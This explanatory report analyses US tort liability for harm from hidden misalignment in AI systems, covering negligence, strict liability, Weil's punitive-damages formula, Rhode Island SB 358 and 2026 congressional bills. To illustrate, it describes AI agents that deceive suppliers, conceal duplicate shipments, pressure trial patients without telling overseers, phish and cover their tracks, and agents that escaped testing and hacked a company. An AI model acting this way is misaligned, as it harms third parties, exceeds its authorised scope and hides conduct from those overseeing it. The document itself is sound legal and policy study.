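# Tort liability for harms from latent misalignment in AI systems

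## How tort law works, and why hidden misalignment is a hard case for it

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people who have been harmed sue whoever caused the harm and recover money. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Filan in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that it covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract. His examples were a car crash, a punch in the face, medical malpractice and an injury from a faulty product. In the United States, judges have made most of this law case by case, and each state has its own version, which its legislature can change.

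The same law applies to developers, the companies that train AI models. An AI system can have a flaw in its goals or dispositions that every test misses and that is discovered only when someone gets hurt. *Alignment* means giving a system the goals and dispositions its developer intends. Alignment research, training and testing are expensive, and customers mostly cannot see what they achieved. A developer that expects tort law to make it pay for the harm its systems cause has a reason to spend money on preventing that harm.

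Scholars dispute how strong this reason is. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives tort law a useful but subsidiary role, mainly as a stopgap until regulation arrives. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) answers that liability directly addresses the core problem. The two sides largely agree on current law and the economics behind it.

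### What a claimant must show

In an ordinary injury suit, the claimant must prove four things, which Super Lawyers' *Liability and Risk Management* sets out for AI cases: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link, and an injury. The claim fails if any one is missing.

Duty is rarely an obstacle when the harm is physical. Everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, and a company owes it to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including people with whom it has no contract. But the duty covers purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that malfunctions because its developer was careless and defrauds a consumer. Under existing negligence doctrine,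 the consumer has no claim against the developer because the loss is purely economic. Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen this duty.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care. Judges decide whether a duty exists, and juries usually decide whether the defendant breached it. Evidence that the defendant violated a safety statute or skipped precautions the rest of its industry takes weighs heavily.

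The breach must also be both an actual cause of the injury, meaning the injury would not have happened without it, and a proximate cause, which roughly means that the injury was a foreseeable result. With AI, even the actual cause can be hard to identify. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that if a thief uses a model to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

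A claimant who proves all this receives compensatory damages, which are meant to leave the claimant as well off as if the injury had never happened. Courts can also award punitive damages, but under current law only where the defendant acted with malice or recklessness.

Few claims reach judgment, since most viable ones settle first. The elements of a tort still matter because each side bargains based on what a court would probably do, so a gap in the claimant's proof lowers the settlement.

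### Negligence, products liability and strict liability

Liability rules differ mostly in what the claimant must prove about the defendant's conduct. Negligence requires proof of carelessness, so a company that took reasonable care owes nothing, however bad the result.

Products liability is based on a defect in the product rather than carelessness by the seller. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, summarize it as a rule that makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from the foreseeable use of products with a defective design, a manufacturing fault or inadequate accompanying information. Every copy of an AI model shares the dispositions it acquired in training, so a bad disposition would presumably count as a design defect. Products liability is only partly "strict", as lawyers often call it, because some of its tests for a defective design come close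 to negligence. These tests differ from state to state.

Products liability also requires that an AI model be a product. Software may instead be a service, and Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled the point. The rule also depends on a sale or some other commercial distribution, so on Ramakrishnan's reading it would not cover harm that starts inside a developer's own laboratory before any sale. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI model escaped from a contained testing environment and hacked into another company's online database.

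Under strict liability in the full sense, defendants are liable for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were. American courts reserve it for a short list of "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbor who blasts with dynamite and one whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand. The claimant must show that the activity belongs on the list and that it caused the harm. Weil would add developing the most advanced AI systems to the list. But courts rarely expand it, and they typically decline to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once it has left the manufacturer's hands.

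For now, ordinary negligence is the only rule that clearly applies to AI developers, according to Ramakrishnan. The first large group of suits against makers of general-purpose models is in the courts, and many allege that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves or others. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several cases of this kind, but settlements create no precedent. When the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that writes influential summaries of the law, took up AI liability in 2024, it chose to draft principles instead of a summary because there were not yet enough decided cases to summarize, as Mark Geistfeld, who leads the drafting, explained in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Geistfeld expected difficulties from, among other things, the opacity of AI decision-making and the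 long chain of companies between a model and its user.

### Why paying afterwards can prevent harm

Driving puts other people at risk. Economists call this risk an externality because the driver does not bear it. If drivers must pay for the injuries they cause, they have a reason to put their phones away and skip trips that are not worth the risk. Weil told Filan that AI has the same problem, because the price a customer pays a developer for a system leaves out the danger that using it creates for everyone else.

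*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) gives the standard model. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The expected cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. Under strict liability, the company pays for its care and for *h* whenever there is an accident. Its own expected cost is then the same sum, so it chooses the best level of care out of self-interest.

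Negligence can produce the same result if courts set the standard of reasonable care exactly at the best level. A company that spends too little to meet the standard must also pay for accidents, which makes its total cost higher than if it had met the standard. Spending more than the standard requires gains the company nothing, so it spends just enough to meet it.

Negligence requires a court to know more than strict liability does. To apply negligence well, the court must work out how each extra dollar of care changes the probability of an accident, and it must observe how much care the company took. Under strict liability, in Shavell's model, it need only observe the harm. Shavell adds that negligence fails to control conduct that is hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development. This is a problem for alignment, because much alignment work is research and development.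 A jury is poorly placed to decide whether reasonable care required six more months on a training method that might not have worked.

In Shavell's account, tort law's justification depends heavily on prevention. Estimates suggest that legal and other administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, and ordinary insurance compensates people far more cheaply. If the prospect of paying damages does not change what companies do, most of the economic case for tort law fails.

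### A flaw that nobody can see

Weil and colleagues sort AI failures into three kinds. A system may lack the ability its job requires, a user may direct it to do harm, or the system may be able to do the job but have goals that conflict with the user's. *Latent misalignment* is a form of the third kind in which a disposition to act against the developer's or user's intentions stays undetected until it causes harm.

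A small chain of cafés might hand its purchasing to an AI agent, a system that can plan and carry out tasks by itself. The owner tells the agent to keep the shelves full and the bills low. For months it compares prices, sends orders and pays invoices, and nobody complains. Then a supplier refuses to lower its price, and the agent invents a cheaper quote from a competitor. When another supplier ships an order twice by mistake, the agent keeps the extra goods and does not mention them. The owner, who sees only a lower bill, never wanted this. The developer did not intend it, and none of the developer's tests revealed it.

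AI models have shown this behavior in simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes tests in which AI models each received $500, a simulated vending machine and one simulated year to make as much money as possible. All three new models deceived suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and xAI's Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. In an earlier run, Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. A model told to make as much money as it can is arguably following its instructions too literally, which is a milder problem than having goals of its own. The tests found these flaws, whereas a latent flaw would be the same disposition in a system that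 behaves honestly in every situation the testers thought to try.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether an AI system failed because it was confused or because it was misaligned. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) mentions that OpenAI's experimental agent Operator reportedly spent someone's money without authorization, and that the same lapse in its safeguards might have allowed much larger losses. Either confusion or misalignment could explain this, and the person whose money it spent would have no easy way to find out which.

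Markets can deal with some dangerous products without courts. Shavell notes that if customers know the risks perfectly, they pay less for a risky product, which gives the seller a strong reason to fix it. This doesn't work for the café's agent, because the owner doesn't know about the disposition and might not mind much even if they did, since suppliers bear the loss. In the vending test, a buyer who compared only the average final balances would have picked GPT-6 Sol, with $14,428 against $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Opus 5.5, and would have learned nothing about the unpaid goods.

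Regulators are in a better position than buyers because they can demand documents and tests. But they can reward only what they can check, so they will miss a disposition that the tests fail to detect. Outsiders also see little of how the systems are developed. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), one of several works to make this point, calls the leading developers' practices highly opaque. Weil went further in the conversation with Filan, saying that even the leading laboratories do not really know how to build safe systems, so the government can hardly prescribe the steps.

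A rule based only on the outcome seems to avoid these difficulties, because nobody has to know in advance what the flaw is or which precaution would remove it. The developer knows it will pay if something goes wrong, and it can look for problems where no inspector would think to look. Weil regards this as the key advantage of liability over regulation.

This advantage belongs mainly to strict liability, though. Under negligence, a court asks what a reasonable developer would have done, so the developer owes nothing if no reasonable test would have exposed the flaw. Under products liability, the claimant must show that the flaw counts as a defect. Someone also has to notice the harm and trace it to the system under any of these rules.

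### A worked example

Suppose that an AI system has a 1% chance of carrying a hidden flaw that will cause $10 billion of harm. Filan reckons that $10 billion corresponds to about a thousand deaths, at the roughly $10 million per life that US agencies use. The expected harm is $100 million. If $30 million of alignment work would cut the chance to 0.5%, it would save society $50 million in expected harm, so it is worth doing.

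Whether the work is worth doing *for the company* depends on how much it reduces the company's expected liability, meaning the damages it expects to pay after allowing for the chance that it never has to. If strict liability worked perfectly, the work would save the company the same $50 million, and the company would go ahead. If claimants win only 40% of the time, the saving falls to 40% of $50 million, or $20 million. The saving is also $20 million if claimants always win but the company can pay only $4 billion before it runs out of money, because the work then removes a 0.5% chance of losing $4 billion. If both things are true, the saving is 40% of $20 million, or $8 million.

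| Situation | What the work saves the company | Does the company pay $30 million for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants always win and collect in full | $50 million | Yes |
| Claimants win 40% of the time | $20 million | No |
| The company can pay only $4 billion | $20 million | No |
| Claimants win 40% of the time and the company can pay only $4 billion | $8 million | No |

The company's saving is the drop in probability, times the chance that claimants win, times the smaller of the harm and what the company can pay. With these numbers, the company does the work only if it expects to pay more than 60% of the harm on average. It still does the work if the only shortfall is that claimants win 75% of the time, or that it can pay only $7.5 billion of the $10 billion. If both are true, the saving is about $28 million, slightly less than the work costs, so the company doesn't do it.

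This all assumes that the company's managers believe the chance is 1%. The flaw is hidden from them too, so they act on their own estimate. If they think the chance is 0.1% and that the work would halve it, they will expect the work to save $5 million, even if the courts never miss a claim.

### Where the incentive leaks

The 40% stands for harm that claimants fail to prove. Some victims never discover that an AI system was involved, others cannot show a breach or a defect, and some losses are too small to justify a lawsuit. One response is to raise the damages in the cases that do succeed. Shavell gives the formula: if an injurer pays with probability *q*, damages of *h* divided by *q* restore the full incentive. In the example that means $25 billion, which would work for a company with $25 billion and do nothing for a company with $4 billion. (Some of the argument for punitive damages rests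 on this idea.)

The $4 billion is harm that the company cannot pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Once it is bankrupt, causing further harm costs it nothing.

The example treats the harm as immediate, but a hidden flaw may take years to cause damage, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that several years or even decades can pass between the filing of a tort claim and a final judgment. Suppose that the $10 billion harm and the payment both come ten years from now. A company that wants a 10% annual return on its money values the $50 million saving at about $19 million today and turns the work down. At a 3% rate, which is closer to what a government might use, the saving is worth about $37 million today and the work still makes sense. Managers who expect to have moved on by then may discount the saving even more steeply.

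Finally, some of the benefit of alignment research goes to other companies. Weil (2024), who is more optimistic about liability than almost anyone, concedes in *The limits of liability* that it is a poor tool here. Alignment research is what economists call a public good, because one company's use of an idea leaves no less of it for anyone else, and it is hard to use the idea without revealing it. If three rivals have systems with the same hidden flaw and could copy the remedy for free, the research is worth $200 million to society, but the company that pays for it saves only its own $50 million. That company will still do the research if it costs $30 million, but not if it costs $60 million, even if every victim can prove the harm and collect in full. At $60 million, each of the four companies does best by waiting for one of the others to do the research.

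## The case for strict liability and punitive damages

Weil concedes that liability will not motivate companies to do alignment research that every rival can copy. He thinks it could motivate most other precautions if courts or legislatures changed two rules. Companies that develop the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems would be strictly liable for the harm those systems do. If a system did modest harm in a way that pointed to a much larger danger, the developer would also owe punitive damages for the larger danger. Strict liability would help victims who cannot prove carelessness, and punitive damages would make developers pay for the risk of harm too large for any company to compensate.

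Weil has made this argument since 2024 and returned to it after AI agents broke into government and company computers in 2026. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes that would make AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

### Precautions that negligence leaves out

When an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other road users or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. They would check whether the developer used well-established alignment techniques and safety practices, but not whether it was reasonable to build the system at all, given how little anyone knows about controlling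 it.

In 2024 Weil gave the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. If OpenAI ran all the standard training and tests, and someone then got around the safeguards and used the model for a huge internet scam, OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The victims would have to name a well-established precaution that OpenAI skipped and prove it would have prevented their loss.

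Suppose a developer has run every test that is standard in the industry, and a 2% chance remains that its new system will cause $20 billion of harm. Waiting six months for better tools to inspect the system would halve that chance and cost $150 million in lost sales. The wait is worthwhile because it would prevent $200 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the developer has already met the standard of care, so it owes nothing either way and releases the system now. Under strict liability, if it can pay in full, it expects to pay $400 million in damages if it releases the system now and $200 million if it waits, so it waits, without a judge or jury having to consider whether it should.

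The developer would weigh its other options in the same way, including a different system architecture, research into how the model works internally, and more testing before its own staff start using the model. It would also weigh not releasing the system, an option a negligence court would almost never consider.

Weil answers the common worry that such a broad rule would slow innovation by arguing that developers and their customers should be willing to cover the cost of the harm if the benefits are larger. If customers value the system in the example at $3 billion, the developer can raise its price, accept $400 million of expected liability and still release it. Liability starts to discourage release only when the expected harm comes close to the benefits, and society should want the developer to hesitate at that point.

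Strict liability also needs no prior agreement on how dangerous AI is. A legislature that writes safety rules has to settle that question first, because stricter rules cost more from the day they take effect. Experts are far apart on it. Some think catastrophe is likely and close, and others think the fear is overblown, so Weil expects rules that are either too weak to matter or too strict to be worth the cost. Under liability, the amount that developers pay depends on the injuries that actually happen. If the optimists are right, developers pay little. (Advocates of regulation reply that some harms are too large to learn from afterwards.)

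This argument is stronger for compensation than for prevention. Because developers act on their own estimate of the danger, a company run by optimists will do little until the injuries start. But it would also lobby against strict rules, and it would have no reason to do more than the rules required. Weil similarly argues that when a regulator must approve each product before sale, the company has much less reason to keep looking for problems after approval.

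### Why frontier AI might count as abnormally dangerous

American courts could impose strict liability without a new statute by treating frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. In a widely used formulation, an activity qualifies if it is uncommon and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting qualifies because few people do it and a careful crew can calculate the charge, clear the area and still send a rock through someone's window.

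Frontier AI arguably meets the first condition because nobody yet knows how to align advanced systems reliably. Weil draws on Anthropic's 2024 letter to California lawmakers about SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor later vetoed. The letter described AI safety as a new field in which best practices are still a subject of original research. Anthropic wanted companies to share liability for a catastrophe if their safety plans fell short of best practices and that shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. Weil answered that if the field is that immature, a company can follow every best practice and still release a dangerous system. If the best available safeguards might not stop someone from using a model to help shut down a city's power grid, the responsible choice may be to wait for better ones.

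Whether the second condition is met depends on how the court describes the activity. Using a chatbot is common, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a claimant would want the court to treat training as the activity.

Even if a court accepted the argument, the doctrine would cover only physical injury and damage, so it would do little for the suppliers that the café's purchasing agent cheated. The harm must also arise from whatever makes the activity dangerous. If a truck delivering chips to the developer's data center hits a cyclist, the ordinary rules for drivers apply.

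Courts can adopt a rule like this only when a suitable case reaches them, which may be years after the developer made its decisions. A statute can announce the rule in advance. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm from their models, on the ground that the activity is "ultra-hazardous", an older term for "abnormally dangerous". Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model acted on its own. According to the institute's summary, if several frontier developers had a part in the model, a victim could collect the full amount from any of them, and they would then divide the cost based on how much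 each contributed.

The model bill's strict liability rule applies only when the harm is catastrophic. Weil thinks liability that begins with a catastrophe is inadequate for the largest risks, because by then there may be nobody able to pay or nobody left to sue.

### Punitive damages for near misses

An accident that killed a million people would exhaust any plausible insurance policy and leave the developer judgment-proof, and human extinction would produce no lawsuits. Weil pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed a public statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority. Yet Anthropic's letter supported liability only after an actual catastrophe, so that liability would not cover extinction.

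Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In his example, a drug company has put an AI system in charge of a clinical trial, and the drug could seriously harm some of the people who take it. The system struggles to recruit enough patients honestly. Instead of reporting this to its human overseers, it deceives and pressures people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue.

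Compensatory damages would cover the harm to those patients. But the drug company presumably did not want the system to lie, and would not have used the system if it had expected that. Weil regards the case as a near miss because the system revealed its misalignment over something fairly small, so its developer can now retrain it or shut it down. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved perfectly for years while waiting for a chance to escape human control. The companies could not have known which kind of system they would get, so they risked getting the worse kind when they trained and deployed it.

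The patients would therefore receive compensation plus a share of punitive damages, which would total the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could pay for. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil supposes that training and deploying the system created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction. The punitive damages would then be a millionth of the harm from extinction. At $10 million per life, the figure used in the last section, and counting only the 8 billion people alive today, that harm is $80 quadrillion, so the punitive damages would be $80 billion.

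An injury from an AI system would qualify only if a company trying to prevent it would normally reduce the risk of catastrophe as well. Deceiving patients is a good candidate, since whatever makes a system less willing to deceive patients probably makes it less willing to deceive its overseers. If the system had recruited everyone honestly and then got a dose wrong because it misread a table, teaching it to read tables more accurately would prevent the injury but do little about the risk of catastrophe.

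Weil's proposal would allow punitive damages without malice or recklessness, even where the developer was only strictly liable. It would also base awards on disasters that did not happen, for which courts have no precedent. A court could add frontier AI to the list of abnormally dangerous activities with little effect on other law, but changing the rules on punitive damages would affect every kind of case, so the punitive damages half of the proposal probably needs a statute.

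### The formula

Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages that each claimant should receive:

*S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)*

- *S* is the claimant's punitive damages.
- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, with each catastrophe weighted by its probability.
- *CP* is the claimant's compensatory damages.
- *CT* is the total expected harm from the same conduct that the defendant could compensate, so *CP/CT* is the claimant's share of it.
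- *EP* is an elasticity, which here means how much the uninsurable risk falls when precautions make the claimant's injury less likely. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, *EP* is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, *EP* is 0.2.
- *EA* is the average of that elasticity over all the compensable harms.

Suppose that *N* is $1 billion, one patient's compensatory damages are $2 million, and the total compensable harm is $100 million. The patient's share of the compensable harm is 2%, and 2% of *N* is $20 million. If the patient's injury is more closely connected to the uninsurable risk than the average injury, with a relative elasticity *EP/EA* of 1.5, the punitive damages are $30 million, or 15 times the patient's loss. The US Supreme Court rarely accepts a ratio that high. Another patient with a $2 million injury and a relative elasticity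 of 0.5 would receive $10 million in punitive damages.

The elasticities change how much each claimant receives, but not how much the developer pays in total. If the average *EA* weights each injury in proportion to its size, the punitive awards add up to *N*. The developer in this example therefore expects to pay $100 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages.

Suppose the developer can choose between two precautions. A filter that blocks the particular trick the system used on patients would halve the compensable harm but leave the system's tendency to deceive unchanged. Alignment work that reduced that tendency would halve both the compensable harm and the uninsurable risk.

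| Precaution | Compensable harm left | Uninsurable risk left | Saving with compensatory damages only | Saving with Weil's punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $1 billion | None | None |
| Filter | $50 million | $1 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| Alignment work | $50 million | $500 million | $50 million | $550 million |

With compensatory damages alone, the two precautions are worth the same to the developer, so it will choose the cheaper one, which is probably the filter. With the punitive damages, the alignment work is worth 11 times as much as the filter. The formula's main appeal to anyone worried about hidden misalignment is that it rewards developers for removing the cause of a problem rather than the symptom that got them sued.

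Weil acknowledges an exception. If a filter prevented every compensable injury, nobody could sue and there would be no punitive damages, but the uninsurable risk would remain. The scheme also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes.

Weil defines *CT* as the total *expected* compensable harm, but when he discusses how to estimate it, he describes the harm the system has *actually* done by the time its developer withdraws it. These can be very different. Suppose *N* is $1 billion, and the system has a one-in-four chance of doing $400 million of compensable harm and otherwise does none. The expected harm is $100 million. If *CT* is $100 million, each dollar of injury brings $10 of punitive damages, so the developer pays $4 billion if the harm happens, or $1 billion on average. If *CT* is $400 million, the developer pays $1 billion if the harm happens, or $250 million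 on average. Only the first version makes the developer expect to pay for all the risk it creates, but it requires the jury to estimate how likely the accident was beforehand.

### Estimating the uninsurable risk

*N* is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests using evaluations, the tests that groups such as METR and Apollo Research run to find out what AI models can do and how they tend to behave. For each route to catastrophe, testers would use some tests to estimate the probability that the system is capable of taking it, and others to estimate the probability that it would take it if it could. If there is a 10% chance that the system is capable of causing a $2 trillion disaster, and a 0.1% chance that a capable system would cause it, that route adds $200 million to *N*. Five such routes would make up the $1 billion in the example. The total is a lower bound, because the testers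 may have missed some routes.

Weil would have the jury estimate *N* as of the day the developer trained or deployed the system, based on what the developer knew or should have known then. The jury would ignore what everyone knows by the time of the trial, which is that the system was misaligned and that this particular system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, since its developer has probably withdrawn it.

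For a hidden flaw, *N* measures how likely it was that a system trained and tested in this way would carry a dangerous disposition and act on it. A developer whose tests found nothing would still owe something, because clean tests do not make that probability zero. A developer that did more alignment work than its rivals would owe less if it could persuade the jury that the work had lowered the probability.

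The disagreement about how dangerous AI is also affects *N*. If one expert testified that the chance of catastrophe was one in a hundred and another that it was one in a million, their estimates of *N* would differ by a factor of 10,000. Weil accepts that there may be no single correct value and asks the jury to choose one within the range that a reasonable person should have reached. The jury would therefore have to decide how dangerous AI is, for one company and one system, although he says legislatures get stuck on that question.

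Even if juries could do all this, Weil does not think liability could deal with every AI risk. Nobody could sue over an AI system's interference in an election, because no particular person could claim the injury. If a developer publishes model details that help its rivals catch up, and one of them rushes out a careless product, the victims of that product could not plausibly sue the first developer. The law generally protects governments from such suits, and officials respond more to political pressure than to financial loss. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. They would still be liable for injuries in countries with strict ones, but victims might struggle to collect from a company with few assets there.

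### Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358

Weil helped design a narrower rule for Rhode Island, Senate Bill 358, and explains it with the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent concludes that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities. It also covers its tracks, so a careful user would neither prevent this nor find out about it. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have stopped the agent, and they may not be able to.

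Under SB 358, a victim would instead have to prove that the AI system's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been.

Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer was thinking. Fraud, for example, generally involves knowing that a statement is false, and many people doubt that an AI system knows anything. Under the bill, if a judge or jury would infer the necessary state of mind from the same behavior in a human, they would presume that the AI system had it too, unless the developer rebutted the presumption.

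The bill would make a developer liable, regardless of its own fault, when its AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it. If an AI system drives as well as a careful person and still hits someone, the developer would owe nothing, because the same conduct by a human would not be a tort. The nearest existing parallel is the rule that employers must pay for torts their employees commit on the job, even if the employers did nothing wrong.

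This suits hidden misalignment well because the victim does not need to find the flaw. The supplier that lost money to the café's purchasing agent could point to the invented quote, which might well be fraud if a human purchasing manager had sent it. It would not have to examine the model or identify a test that the developer should have run. It would be harder to prove that the café's owner could not have foreseen the trick. Once it becomes widely known that AI agents invent quotes, a court may decide that the owner should have expected it, and the developer would no longer be liable under the bill for the same flaw.

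SB 358 also offers no remedy for catastrophes that no company could pay for. It was still a proposal when Weil defended it in June 2025. In 2026, Ramakrishnan found that ordinary negligence is the only rule that clearly applies to AI developers, which suggests that no state has put a similar law into effect.

### Proposals in Congress

Hacking by AI agents prompted the federal proposals of fall 2026. In the July escape from OpenAI's testing environment, about 1,200 agents tried to steal data from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to hide what they had done. AI agents also attacked the systems of several US government departments and the Australian government.

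The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits these incidents poorly. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company this happens to could plausibly say it did not know its agents might do this. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Department of Justice cybersecurity unit, said he would not base a charge on the law as it stands.

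On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on such attacks. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, testified that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read "like a criminal indictment". His comparison is close to SB 358's question of what the same conduct would be if a human had done it. The subcommittee's chair, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, said that AI agents are products and that the people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

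Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act the next day. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its main provisions. The bill would amend the hacking law so that developers face criminal and civil liability if they fail to take reasonable measures against hacking and knew or should have known that their agents were capable of it. Companies and people who operate agents would be liable if they knew that an agent would recklessly cause damage through hacking. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both developers and operators.

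The bill does not create strict liability. Any developer of a frontier model should know by now that its agents can hack, so most cases against developers would depend on whether their safeguards were reasonable. That is the same test as in negligence, but the bill adds criminal penalties. A developer that had run the usual tests and found nothing would have a good defense, and Weil wants to close that gap. An earlier bill from Hawley and the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply products liability to AI systems and let private claimants sue over defective designs, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary.

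Ohm wanted the senators to go further. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyberattack causes serious physical injury or death, and a right for consumers to sue under the hacking law. His strict liability rule would cover much less than Weil's because it would exclude AI systems that injure people without hacking anything, such as the one in the clinical trial.

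A week after the hearing, on October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue them. Weil worries most about third parties. Unlike customers, they can't switch to another developer after being harmed, for example when an agent steals their identity.

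Neither proposal is close to becoming law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, says Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced their bill, while LaCasse describes only a plan to do so. Trahan's proposal is a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

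The White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, but legal experts say existing US law may not cover rogue agents, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the experts are right, Congress or the states would have to change the law before the White House could rely on lawsuits, so it has its own reason to care how these bills turn out.

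## The case for regulation first, with tort law filling gaps

Van der Merwe and two colleagues think that if lawmakers had to choose between regulators and courts, they should probably choose regulators. Since lawmakers can have both, lawsuits would serve as a stopgap while the United States has few rules for frontier AI, and as a backup once it has them. Weil's 2024 case for making tort law the centerpiece of AI governance was a reply to their article, published three months earlier.

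Proponents of regulation first use "regulation" to mean requirements that apply before any harm occurs. A legislature or agency would set safety standards, and officials would check whether companies meet them and penalize those that don't. A stricter version would require companies to get a license for activities that are especially likely to threaten national security.

### Why lawsuits would not be enough

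Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that victims may be unable to trace the harm, companies may be unable to pay for it, and courts are slow. They add that a developer may owe less than it could afford, because judges sometimes limit liability for very large disasters on the ground that "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability is unfair.

Supporters of putting regulation first also worry that liability would fail to hold back the developers that most underestimate their risk. Suppose five developers have similar systems, each with a 1% chance of carrying a hidden flaw that would do $10 billion of harm. Releasing a system is worth $60 million to its developer, but the expected harm is $100 million, so none should be released. The developers, however, estimate the chance of a flaw at 0.3%, 0.8%, 1%, 1.2% and 2%. Four expect to lose money and hold back, while the one with the lowest estimate releases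 its system. This resembles the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates a prize wins the auction. A rule requiring all five to take the same precautions would not depend on each developer's estimate of its own risk.

Van der Merwe and colleagues would keep tort law even under strong regulation. AI may change faster than an agency can rewrite its rules, while a court looks at the facts of each case after the harm has happened. Companies can also influence one agency more easily than judges and juries in 50 states, although business groups have long lobbied for laws that limit tort suits.

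Regulation and lawsuits can also reinforce each other. A company that breaks a safety rule risks damages as well as a fine, because courts treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence. Courts usually regard compliance as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, so a company can follow the rules and still be found negligent. Van der Merwe and colleagues are wary of changing this, because if the law shielded every compliant developer from liability, developers would have less reason to exceed the rules, and safety practices could stop improving while the field is still young.

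Lawsuits can uncover facts that regulators lack. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private suits have helped prompt car recalls. In one pending chatbot case, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week.

Van der Merwe and colleagues are more hopeful than Weil about current law. They imagine a user who tells a model to make money, and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The case is nearly the same as Weil's example of the phishing agent. They find it plausible that the developer is already liable for negligence, since it could arguably have foreseen such behavior. Weil thinks the victims may lose because they can't identify the precaution that the developer skipped. Both could be right, because a jury could know that some agents steal without knowing which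 test would have caught this one.

### Weil's reply

A government can use either taxes or damages to make companies bear the costs they impose on others, and Weil argues that damages are the better choice for AI. A tax suits climate change because economists can estimate the damage done by a ton of carbon dioxide, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power plant. Weil thinks a tax on AI would be hard to set because nobody can say how much danger a given training decision adds, but victims can more often trace the harm to a particular system and its developer. This argument only partly applies to hidden misalignment, because the harm may be hard to trace as well.

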